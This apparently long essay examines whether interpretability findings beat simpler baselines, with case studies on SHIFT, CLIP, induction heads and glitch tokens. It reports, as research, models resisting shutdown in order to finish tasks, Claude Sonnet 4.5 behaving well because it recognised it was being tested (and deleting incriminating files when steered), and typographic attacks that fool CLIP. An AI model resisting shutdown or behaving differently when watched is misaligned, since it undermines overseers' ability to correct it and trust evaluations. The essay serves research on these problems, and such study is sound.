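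However, a test can expose a false sense of understanding without comparing interpretability to other methods. The microprocessor test did this because engineers already knew the right answer. Gao's circuit test can do it too, since if the model fails when researchers disable everything outside the circuit, the explanation was incomplete. Shah wanted to apply interpretability to practical tasks for much the same reason. He thought that people who misunderstood the model would fail at the task, though he didn't necessarily expect interpretability to beat other methods yet. So the blog post's worry is a good objection to ranking all research by its score against prompting, but it doesn't justify leaving claims of understanding untested.

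### Funding research and crediting a result

Deciding whether to fund a line of research is different from deciding whether to credit it with a past result, because funding depends on what the research might achieve. A funder can reasonably back work that has lost every comparison so far, provided that success would be valuable enough and the money wouldn't do more good elsewhere. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its average benefit is 5 units, which is better than a project certain to produce 3. Losing to prompting this year matters to the funder only if it lowers the chance of success or the value of the benefit.

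The chance of a large payoff doesn't show that interpretability deserves credit for something that has already happened. If a team says it needed interpretability to repair a model, the evidence has to come from that repair and from what the team could have done without looking inside the model.

Ngo's argument bears only on funding. It is a relevant reply to Segerie, who was mostly writing about where people should put their effort, but it doesn't help Alice in Casper's parable, whose analysis lost to Bob's look at the training data. Galileo's telescope deserves credit for the discovery of Jupiter's four largest moons, regardless of the later uses of astronomy, because astronomers had watched the planet for centuries without telescopes and hadn't established that the moons were there.

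Until someone builds a method from the research, Shah's argument is also about funding. If a later method succeeds, the earlier research may deserve part of the credit, but that depends on whether the inventors would have had the idea without it, which we can't tell from the citation counts.

The argument about internal questions does affect how much credit interpretability deserves when the claim is about the internals. In the language-switching case, only someone who read the activations could have found the early signs of Russian there. But that observation is no reason to credit interpretability with discovering the faulty training data.

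A tool's result in a contest doesn't establish whether the team behind it understands the model. But a team that claims its tool was needed for a practical result still has to compare it with the alternatives. Orgad and colleagues define an action as a decision that "would not have been taken otherwise", so their definition requires that the finding made a difference. Yet they rate research on how precisely the action is specified and how well the evidence supports its usefulness, and neither scale measures whether the finding made that difference. They put Anthropic's safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the high end of both scales. A finding can rate that high even if the same decision would have been taken without it.

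## The case for fair comparisons and for trying the simplest method first

Samuel Marks takes a position between the critics and the defenders. He thinks a practical result can be credited to looking inside a model, and he has set out rules for deciding when it should be. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has a simpler rule, which is to try the simplest method first. Marks and the team all work on interpretability, and they expect it to do better than other methods in some comparisons and worse in others.

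### What makes a fight fair

Marks wants more interpretability researchers, though not all of them, to show that their methods beat the alternatives on a practical task. The task's goal must be defined without reference to interpretability, as in making a model more honest. Finding the circuit behind the model's honesty would not count, because only an interpretability method could do that, which leaves no other kind of method to compare it with.

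The competing methods must also have the same data and the same access to the model. Suppose a researcher uses a model's weights and some examples of honest answers to make the model more honest. Marks would compare this method with telling the model to be honest, putting the examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model on them. Comparing it only with the unaltered model would show that the method has some effect, which is a much weaker result.

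Finally, the method has to beat the best baseline that exists, which may not be the best one its inventors know. Nobody can be sure of having met this condition, so someone who finds a better baseline can overturn a win years later.

Marks distinguishes three grades of demonstration. In a fair fight, the task can be artificial and its rules can forbid obvious solutions, as long as they apply to everyone. In a no-holds-barred contest, competitors may do whatever works, including collecting new data. A demonstration in the wild tackles a problem that people actually have. Marks asks only for fair fights. He thinks they provide most of the evidence that an insight is real. In his view, the other two grades raise the further question of which problems are likely to occur, and researchers can partly answer that by argument.

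Giving every method the same materials is reasonable if the aim is to check an insight. It is less helpful for judging whether a finding needed interpretability, because a developer with a faulty model isn't limited to those materials. If the interpretability tool wins such a comparison, that shows that no known alternative does as well with the same materials. Only the more demanding grades can show that the developer would have been worse off without the tool.

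As a rule of thumb for choosing tasks, Marks also thinks interpretability is unlikely to beat the best standard training on problems that are easy to trigger and easy to recognise in the outputs. He would include flattery among these. Given inputs and some way of judging the model's behaviour on them, such as labels or grades, standard machine learning is very good at producing a model that behaves well. He also doubts that steering a model with a direction built from examples of good behaviour will beat training on those examples.

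Marks is more hopeful about problems where something blocks the standard approach. Sometimes the developer can't judge the behaviour, for instance because a model cheats on a programming task too subtly for reviewers to notice, or can't get the right data. In one of his examples, a team trains a classifier to recognise pneumonia from chest X-rays, but all the scans showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the others from a second. The classifier may learn to tell the hospitals apart instead. Fixing the data might mean moving sick patients between hospitals. Even so, Marks advises people with a real problem to try to get better data before they turn to interpretability.

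This rule of thumb is about repairing a model and may not apply to diagnosis. Anyone could see Claude replying in the wrong language, so by Marks's reasoning ordinary training should be able to fix it. But the researchers also wanted to know which training data had caused the fault, and Marks lists questions of that kind among those that aren't about behaviour. The rule doesn't cover how best to find the hidden cause of a visible problem.

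### SHIFT and the deleted words

The professor-and-nurse task is a fair fight in Marks's sense. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on only the male professors and female nurses from a public dataset of biographies. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

On this balanced test, the answers of an ordinary classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the person's profession only 61.9% of the time. SHIFT repairs the classifier in four steps:

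1. Find the SAE features that the classifier relies on. For a biography x, the effect of a feature is m(x with the feature set to zero) − m(x), where m measures the classifier's error. Marks and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients, because switching off every feature in turn would take too long. They ended up with 67 features.
2. Have a person inspect each feature, looking at the texts that excite it most and the words it makes more or less likely. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. One of these, for example, promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
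3. Switch off the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biographies, to recover any accuracy lost in the third step.

The main baseline was a concept bottleneck, a classifier whose only inputs are scores for how closely a text matches each concept on a list. Most established methods for removing a misleading cue need some data in which the cue does not predict the label, and the task's rules excluded such data. Hua (2025) later tried a simpler method in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, removing pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier on the remaining text.

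| Method | Correct on profession | Correct on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT, first three steps | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Word deletion, reading layer 1 of the model | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Word deletion, reading layer 4 of the model | 86.5% | not given |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

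SHIFT clearly beat the rival method its inventors chose, and it also beat a version that used individual neurons. The researchers gave up on inspecting neurons by hand because almost none made sense. Even when they used the balanced data to pick neurons to remove, accuracy reached only 75.5%. So SAE features made a real difference among the internal methods.

Word deletion then did as well as SHIFT without any SAE features. Hua also found that ten of the 55 features SHIFT removed sit directly after the embedding layer, where the model has done little more than turn each word into a vector. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, close to the 88.5% from removing all 55. Much of what SHIFT did on this task was therefore similar to deleting words. The other 45 features also contributed, since removing them alone gave 84% accuracy, but accuracy on the worst group was then only 58.5%.

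Word deletion matches SHIFT with further training only when the classifier reads layer 1 of the model. At layer 4, the layer SHIFT's classifier reads, word deletion falls more than six points short. If Hua chose layer 1 because it scored well on the balanced test, his baseline benefited from labels that SHIFT was not allowed to use. But the result probably doesn't depend on that one layer. With a different language model, Hua trained a classifier on the word vectors alone, and after word deletion it reached 92.7%.

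Marks accepted the criticism. In his reply to Hua's post, he distinguished two questions such an experiment can answer. The first is whether the method works as intended. SHIFT does, even though switching off the features could easily have left enough traces of gender for the classifier to pick up again. The second is whether the method outperforms the alternatives, and on that question Hua had refuted him.

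Marks also argued that SHIFT might fail on the same tasks as word deletion. It may have worked on the biographies only because it amounts to deleting words, just as saliency maps turned out to do little more than trace edges. He therefore rejected the defence that, while it is easy to imagine tasks on which word deletion fails, there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail on them. He thought only a test on other tasks could settle this, and he saw very weak evidence in SHIFT's favour from experiments that left the embedding features alone.

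Word deletion requires someone to know already that gender is the problem, whereas a person inspecting SHIFT's features might discover a misleading cue that nobody had suspected. The biography task can't demonstrate this possible advantage, because everyone involved knew about gender from the start. Hua similarly thought his results showed that this dataset was too easy to test SHIFT, not that SHIFT was a bad method.

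The case also shows how hard it is to write down what a sufficient comparison would be. In 2026 Orgad and colleagues published a six-step checklist for interpretability research. It asks researchers to do the following:

- define a problem
- identify who will use the result
- propose a concrete action
- carry it out themselves and show its effects
- test it on large models and natural data
- judge success by practical criteria

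Those criteria include beating standard baselines, and the checklist names prompting and fine-tuning. Word deletion is neither, so a team could follow that advice exactly and still miss the baseline that mattered for SHIFT.

### Starting with the simplest method

Marks's rules apply when a team has a method and wants to show its value, whereas Google DeepMind's team starts from a problem. In December 2025 it recommended what it calls method minimalism, which means trying the simplest and least demanding methods first and adding complexity or inventing something new only when they fail. The methods it suggests trying first include prompting, steering, probes, reading the model's written reasoning, and prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue.

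The team's reasons are mostly practical. Its members admit that they, like other interpretability researchers, are drawn to elaborate techniques because these are more satisfying. Each layer of complexity also adds settings to tune and makes errors harder to find, and this gets worse with large models. The team no longer thinks that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous. It thinks that white-box and black-box methods can both mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to disprove a hypothesis with several kinds of evidence.

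The rule applies even when a team has picked a problem because it thinks only interpretability will work on it. The team argues that researchers who haven't tried the other methods don't know whether those methods would fail. How simple a method is also depends on the tools researchers already have. A laboratory that has built tools to trace a model's computation can treat them as routine, while the same analysis might take an outsider months.

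Unlike Marks, the DeepMind team compares easy techniques with difficult ones. It counts steering and probes among the simple methods, so both groups can include techniques that use a model's internals. If steering beats a sparse autoencoder, that supports method minimalism, but it doesn't show whether someone without access to the internals would have done just as well.

The team also asks for different evidence from different kinds of projects. Researchers who propose a method for solving some type of problem must compare it with baselines. For those who propose an explanation of a model, it matters more that the explanation leads to a surprising prediction that comes true. This leaves room for explanations that don't outperform any alternative, as long as they pass a test they could have failed.

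### Why Gemini resisted being shut down

The team's best example of stopping early is its investigation of shutdown resistance. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, which could be a sign of self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes how the team rebuilt the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

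The model works through maths problems and runs a command to get each new one. On its third request, it is told that the next request will shut the machine down, which would stop it from submitting its answers. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it made that request immediately, a much stricter standard than Palisade's. Even looking around the file system first counted as a failure.

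With no advance warning, the model complied with the shutdown message in 7% of 1,000 runs. When its instructions mentioned that the message might come and required it to allow the shutdown, it complied in 84%. The researchers then read the model's output from the runs where it didn't comply. In every one, it had written that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its work. This suggested that the model lacked a clear priority between the two instructions.

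They tested this idea by changing the prompt. When the instructions said clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, compliance rose to 100% of 1,000 runs. It stayed at 100% when they told the model it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, which should provoke a survival drive if anything does. With the same wording, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully over 500 runs. In another experiment, they restored the unclarified instructions but moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

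This work is careful, and it didn't require examining the model's internals. Still, a perfect score in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the team says that resistance could return in a different setting. The clearer prompt also set the priority and told the model to keep requesting problems. The researchers added the second instruction because the model had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Part of the improvement may come from that instruction.

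Prompts that seem to say the same thing can also have different effects. Palisade's own clarified instructions didn't eliminate resistance, and the DeepMind team also found them less effective when it tried them in its version of the experiment. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Obedience depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and on where it appeared. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

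A commenter on the DeepMind study objected that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is already reasoning in the way that worries people, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. On this view, the result with the clearer prompt only shows that the model currently gives more weight to explicit instructions. A reply defended the study's more modest conclusion. The results don't rule out a general drive to survive, but a model trying to follow conflicting instructions would behave in exactly the same way, so the experiment no longer counts as evidence for such a drive.

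Reading the reasoning and editing the prompt answered the practical question of whether a clear instruction stops the behaviour, but did not fully settle the question about motives. Internal analysis might have helped there, but the team never tried it, because white-box work on such a large model takes a lot of resources and the simple methods had already given an answer. The case is good evidence that this explanation didn't need interpretability, but it gives no reason to think interpretability would have added nothing.

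### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The DeepMind team's leading example is a case from Anthropic in which reading the outputs was not enough. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested the model on 100 invented scenarios that gave it a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence in an audit. It misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% its outputs included a remark that the situation looked like a test.

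In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the researchers next chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent the idea of being tested. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of short prompts. For one of these, they gave the model "The following is a fictional scenario" and then the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then suppressed each direction in turn while the model worked through the scenarios.

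Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Most of them either had no effect on misbehaviour or made the model misbehave in 1–5% of the scenarios, and the highest rate was 8–9%. When the researchers instead suppressed ten SAE features chosen at random, the model mentioned tests a little less often but never misbehaved in an estimated thousand responses. This is good evidence that the misbehaviour doesn't come simply from disturbing the model.

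The random features are a better control for some directions than for others. They had the same strength as the other SAE features, but the researchers did not standardise the strength of the directions made from prompt pairs. According to the DeepMind team, one of those directions gave the best result. The researchers also tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent. Anthropic acknowledges that more systematic methods would increase confidence in such experiments.

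Another possible explanation is that a direction might represent something about ethical behaviour as well as the idea of a test, so that suppressing it directly makes the model less ethical. Anthropic can't rule this out, but considers it less likely because the prompt pairs contain nothing about good or bad conduct. In one case the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic suggests that the steering may have somewhat damaged its reasoning.

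The effect also varied between tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases, while on a test about financial crime misbehaviour stayed at zero. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage prompts, so the new model did better even when steering suppressed its recognition of tests. Anthropic concluded that the improvement was partly genuine and partly due to the model recognising tests. Nanda was less cautious in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), telling an audience that the new model had scored zero because it recognised when it was being tested.

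The suspicion that Sonnet 4.5 was behaving well because it recognised tests came from the model's own words, not from its internals. Anthropic had already noticed that it rarely misbehaved after mentioning a test. A method that compares the output probabilities of two models and exaggerates the difference had also suggested that Sonnet 4.5 might recognise some tests without mentioning them. Steering added evidence that this unspoken recognition affects the model's behaviour. In the case of the deleted files, the unsteered model had refused without mentioning a test, so someone reading only its response would have had no reason to suspect that recognising a test played a part.

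The experiment compared internal directions with one another and with random ones, but it didn't compare steering with a method from outside the model, such as rewriting the scenarios to look more realistic or stating in the prompt that the situation was real. The DeepMind team says it can't think of an alternative it would expect to outperform steering. It points out that models can recognise text written by other models, which rules out most easy ways of producing realistic tests. This is plausible, but Marks and his colleagues also couldn't think of a better rival to SHIFT.

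The comparison included only internal methods, and the simpler one won. Sparse autoencoders, after years of work partly aimed at finding cleaner directions, did not beat a direction made from two short prompts. Nanda concluded that simple work with internals can be useful when ambitious reverse-engineering isn't. In Marks's terms the case is in the wild, since Anthropic had a real model to assess before release, but no one has yet held the fair fight. Researchers could hold one with models whose true behaviour is already known. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua mentions training several models that act differently under evaluation. Researchers could check whether steering or a better prompt comes closer to revealing what such a model does when it thinks no one is testing it.

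### The terms of the contest

People who agree that a comparison should be fair can still disagree about how to run it. The team that tunes the baseline is usually the one that hopes to beat it, and the shutdown study shows how much this can matter. A new white-box method that got Gemini to accept a shutdown in 95% of runs would easily beat the first warning, which achieved 84%, but lose to the DeepMind team's final wording. A paper would call either baseline "prompting". The DeepMind team arrived at the final wording by reading the model's reasoning and revising the prompt to address what they found, and a team that only needs a baseline has little reason to do that much work.

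It helps to invite critics to supply the baseline, as Hua's post did, but this can bias the comparison in the baseline's favor. A critic who tries many versions and reports the best has an advantage over a method that its inventors tested once. The comparison is fairer if both sides get the same number of attempts and neither sees the final test data. SHIFT and word deletion have never been compared on those terms, since their best scores come from different layers of the model.

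It is also unclear how to compare the effort each method takes. Deleting pronouns takes a few lines of code. SHIFT needs a set of sparse autoencoders, which Marks and colleagues say take substantial resources to train, but only once per model, and then someone has to inspect dozens of features. Whether that is too much depends on how often people will reuse the autoencoders. If a tool takes F hours to build and c hours per use, and the simple method takes b hours per use, the tool saves time overall after F/(b − c) uses, as long as c is less than b. With invented figures of 400 hours to build, 5 hours per use and 15 hours for the simple method, the tool starts to save time after 40 uses. A company that audits the same model every week might reach 40 uses within a year, but an academic who wants to fix one classifier would spend less time using the simple method.

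Time spent coming up with the right idea is harder to measure. Word deletion seems to take almost no effort because everybody knows which English words indicate gender. If the misleading cue had been one nobody suspected, the time needed to find it would count too, and SHIFT might then take less work than word deletion.

The hardest choice is which solutions to forbid. The biography task bans examples of male nurses and female professors, although the original dataset contains plenty of both and the researchers had to remove them. Marks admits that SHIFT would lose to someone who collected or generated such examples. The rules also let a person using SHIFT spend an afternoon judging features with the help of extra unlabelled text, but forbid a rival from spending the same afternoon labelling a few dozen biographies of male nurses.

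The ban makes sense if the biographies stand in for a problem where no one can get such examples. The X-ray case comes close to that, and so does a model that misbehaves only when it is certain that no one is testing it. The DeepMind team accepts restrictions for the same reason. To imitate the study of a system much cleverer than its overseers, it suggests forbidding researchers to read a model's outputs and letting them show the outputs only to a weaker model. Such a rule is realistic to the extent that future overseers will be unable to judge what they read, and today's researchers can't check that. They can at least say who would face each restriction in practice and report how the method does without it. Marks has reported this second result for SHIFT.

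## Hindsight and the choice of examples in successes claimed before 2024

In the language-switching case, writing a program that flags English prompts with answers in another language seems obvious partly because Anthropic's researchers have already said what was in the training data. Most arguments about whether a finding needed interpretability have this problem, because someone who knows the answer has to imagine what a team that didn't know it would have tried. These arguments are also usually about cases that people remember because interpretability worked.

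### Knowing the answer

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted in 2003) measured how much learning the outcome changes people's judgement of what they could have foreseen. He gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events and asked how likely each of four outcomes was. One account described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group of 20 students read only the account. Four other groups of 20 also read a sentence saying how the war had ended. Each of these four groups read a different ending, so three of the endings were false.

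| Outcome | Average estimate without any report | Average estimate after reading that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using other events and other students, and in all of them the students who read that an outcome had happened rated it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a group of Hebrew-speaking students, those who read that the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

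Some of this could be sensible learning, since an outcome is evidence about what was likely. So Fischhoff asked 80 more students to read the outcome and then answer as if they hadn't. The instruction made little difference. On average, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who had never seen a report. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't.

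FORRT, a network that promotes open research, keeps an atlas of attempts to repeat well-known studies, and the record for this one is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, by Chen and colleagues (2021), who repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025, so the effect may be less dependable than the original figures suggest. Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 study that is closer to the present problem because it asked people to judge the results of scientific experiments. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that they again found hindsight bias, with 608 people and a smaller effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

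Hindsight bias can mislead critics of interpretability. Once someone has found a fault, a test that would have exposed it takes only one sentence to describe, and critics can easily forget that somebody first had to think of the test. Critics who find every past discovery obvious may also expect too few surprises in future. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's reflection on his own study, treats underestimating how much one has to learn as a form of overconfidence.

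Defenders can make the opposite mistake. A researcher who knows the cause of a fault may look back through weeks of notes and see that a strange pattern in the activations pointed straight to it. At the time, it may have been one of fifty strange patterns, most of which meant nothing. The researcher may overrate that pattern, as the students overrated the officers' caution, and forget an ordinary clue in the outputs that helped just as much.

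### Choosing what to show

The fifty patterns also raise a problem of selection, because readers usually hear only about the one that led to a result. Casper made this complaint about feature visualisation. He compared the images at the head of the well-known 2017 article, which were easy to describe, with a batch from a deep layer of another network in OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of visualisations. The second batch was much murkier, and he said that, in his experience, murky images were typical. The comparison isn't well controlled, since the two sets came from different networks, but anyone could repeat it with a random sample from one network.

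Casper admitted that he also put his best examples first in papers, and he thought this could be justified as a way to give readers a quick intuition. He objected to arguments built from a series of hand-picked examples. Researchers who judge methods by their best examples will also tend to develop methods that do well in the best case, but someone checking a system for dangerous faults needs to know about the average and worst cases.

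The same thing can happen with circuits. A large network contains an enormous number of combinations of neurons and weights, and some will seem to fit a plausible explanation by chance. Casper cited 2020 work by Ramanujan and colleagues, who started with a network of random weights and got it to perform a task just by deleting connections. Finding a small part of a network that can perform a task is therefore weak evidence that the trained network performs it that way.

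Researchers also choose which tasks to study. Casper noted that the papers he reviewed gave no reason for their choice of tasks, none of which seemed especially important for safety. He had no evidence that anyone had tried ten tasks and written up the one that worked, but he complained that a reader couldn't tell whether they had.

Some arithmetic shows why missing failures matter. Suppose 20 projects each compare an interpretability tool with a baseline, none of the tools is any better, and each project has a 5% chance of winning by luck. If the projects are independent, the chance of at least one win is

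1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or 64%. If only the winner publishes, readers see one comparison and one success.

Suppose instead that two of the 20 tools really are better and that each has an 80% chance of showing it. On average there will be 1.6 real wins and 0.9 lucky ones, so over a third of the wins will still be luck. The problem gets worse if teams try several tasks. A team that tries a useless tool on five independent tasks has about a 23% chance of at least one lucky win, so on average four or five of 20 such teams would have one. Real tasks overlap, so the true figure would be lower.

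These calculations apply to contests with noisy scores. They give no reason to think that a discovery anyone can check, such as a prompt that reliably makes a chatbot fail, was a fluke. For such discoveries, selection distorts the estimate of how often looking inside a model leads to one.

Five successes from before 2024 are worth examining with both problems in mind. For each, it helps to establish what the researchers found, which step used the model's internals, what simpler route existed at the time and whether anyone took it. All five are famous, so they can't show how often interpretability projects succeed.

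### A redesigned image classifier

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues set a record on ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Their error rate was 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, complained that nobody clearly understood why such networks worked, so improving them was a matter of "trial-and-error". They developed a technique for tracing activity in a higher layer back to the pixels responsible, and applied it to a copy of Krizhevsky's network.

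The pictures revealed two problems. The filters in the first layer responded to very fine and very coarse detail but to little in between. The second layer contained artefacts because the first layer moved its filters across the image in steps of four pixels. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11×11 pixels to 7×7 and the steps from four pixels to two. *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019), a survey, describes the two designs as almost the same apart from changes of this kind. A single copy of the original network missed the right category in its top five guesses for 18.1% of the validation images. The redesigned network missed it for 16.5%. (Krizhevsky's 16.4% came from averaging several networks.)

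Potts lists this among the clear cases of interpretability leading to a better model. The obvious alternative is to try other settings without looking at any pictures. Filter size and step length are ordinary design choices, and researchers in 2013 already had automated methods for searching settings. Zeiler and Fergus used trial and error in the same paper when they varied the sizes of several layers. Enlarging the middle layers reduced the error from 16.5% to 16.0%.

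But Zeiler and Fergus took about 12 days to train one network on a single graphics card, so 20 trials would have taken 240 days. A picture that suggests which setting to change could save much of that time. They describe the visualisations as having a diagnostic role, which seems fair, but they also say they explored different architectures, and they don't report how many they tried or how well a blind search of the same length would have done.

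Other researchers soon improved on the design by varying settings. In 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman did so with still smaller filters and many more layers, but they knew that smaller first-layer filters had worked for Zeiler and Fergus, so theirs was not an independent test. Looking inside the network probably saved Zeiler and Fergus time, but the improvement didn't require it, since a patient engineer could have found the same two numbers.

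### Labels that fool CLIP

In January 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. People can use it as a classifier by giving it the category names. In March, Goh and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that some of CLIP's neurons responded to an idea in several forms. One fired for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name.

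Some neurons in CLIP reacted so strongly to text that the researchers wondered whether handwriting alone could fool the model. They stuck a handwritten paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with over 99% confidence. Studying the neurons led them to this test, but running it required only a labelled apple and the model's output.

The simpler route was to start from the fact that CLIP could read, which OpenAI had reported at its release. OpenAI had tested the model on images of printed words and on handwritten digits, and it got 88% of the digits right. A tester who knew this might have asked what happens when the text in a picture contradicts the object. Psychologists have used a similar test since the 1930s, asking people to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. OpenAI had released a version of CLIP that anyone could run, so outsiders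 could have tried the label.

Nobody seems to have published the attack in those two months. Lemesle and colleagues later built a purely behavioural test for it, borrowing from psychology, but they already knew about the apple example. But two months is a short time, and with many people experimenting with CLIP, someone would probably have found the weakness before long. Still, knowing that CLIP can read doesn't imply that it will classify an apple by the word on a scrap of paper, and that step may have been larger than it seems in hindsight.

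Another attack in the same article relied more on the model's internals. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP recognised piggy banks partly through a neuron for money, which also fired for strings of dollar signs. When they wrote dollar signs over a picture of a dog, the model classified it as a piggy bank. A tester without access to the internals would naturally write "piggy bank", and some might have thought of dollar signs, but the neuron gave a specific reason to try them. This variant is therefore better evidence that interpretability helped than the general weakness, which could be found without it, though the variant is a less important finding.

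### Induction heads

Induction heads continue a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. After "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once, they help the model predict "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears again. Elhage and colleagues (2021) described these heads in small two-layer models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) then claimed that the heads explain a sudden improvement early in training.

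Olsson and colleagues measured the improvement by comparing a model's error on the 500th token of a passage with its error on the 50th. A model that uses context well should do better later in the passage. In models with at least two layers, this advantage grew abruptly during training, at the same time as induction heads formed. The overall training curve also has a visible bump at that point.

Neither measurement requires looking inside the model. Anyone who trains a model records the overall error, and anyone with saved copies from different stages of training could calculate the error by position. Researchers had already plotted error by position for other purposes. So finding the jump didn't require interpretability, which fits Segerie's view that explanation follows discovery.

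The account of induction heads suggested a way to test what causes the jump. One-layer models normally don't show it, which the account explains by the standard mechanism's need for two layers. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could form something equivalent. The jump then appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in larger ones. Training curves could confirm this result, but they gave no reason to try that alteration. The researchers also removed the heads from small models, which made the models worse at using context. For large models, they acknowledged that their evidence was mostly correlational.

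Potts also claims that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which are alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models. State space models process long texts with less computation, but early versions were worse at language. Potts names two successors, H3 and BASED.

Fu, Dao and colleagues introduced H3 in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). They tested small models on two artificial tasks and used the models' failures to guide H3's design. One task came from the work on induction heads and required the model to recall which token had followed a special marker. The other was associative recall, in which the model sees pairs of symbols and must give the partner of one of them.

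| Model | Induction task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces, another | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention, as in a transformer | 100% | 100% |

The associative recall task was older than induction heads. Graves and colleagues had used a version of it in 2014 to test networks with an external memory. The recall task would have exposed the same kind of weakness, though less dramatically. The induction task probably made the weakness harder to ignore, and Fu, Dao and colleagues cited the work it came from. This supports some influence but doesn't show that H3 would not have existed without that work.

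The case for BASED is even weaker. It built on *Zoology* (2023), in which Arora and colleagues compared the predictions of different architectures on real text. They found that 82% of the gap between transformers and one family of alternatives came from recalling something mentioned earlier in the passage. To measure this, they sorted predictions by whether the same pair of tokens had already appeared, which requires only the text and the models' outputs. They knew about induction heads and may have looked for this pattern because of them, but the analysis could have been done without that knowledge.

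### Glitch tokens

Language models read text in chunks called tokens. GPT-2 and GPT-3 use the same 50,257 tokens, and each model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found that some of these tokens make the models behave strangely. When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat certain strings, it replied with evasions, insults or unrelated words, and it answered one string with "You are a banana."

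The researchers found the odd tokens by accident while developing a way to generate prompts that produce a chosen output. As part of that work, they sorted embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each one. The same few strings kept appearing, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". An online search turned up nothing substantial, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute".

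The researchers studied the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary. GPT-3's embeddings were not public, so they used the internals of the other two models to find strings worth trying on GPT-3, then discovered the fault by prompting it.

Rumbelow and Watkins's internal explanation was less successful than the hint. They first guessed that the odd tokens were closest to the origin of the embedding space, which was wrong. They then guessed that the tokens lay close to the average of all the embeddings. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), they report that this held for GPT-J and the small version of GPT-2, but that in the largest version of GPT-2 the odd tokens tended to be as far from the average as possible. They also checked that the models could repeat other strings after seeing three examples.

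| Model | Odd tokens repeated | Random English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

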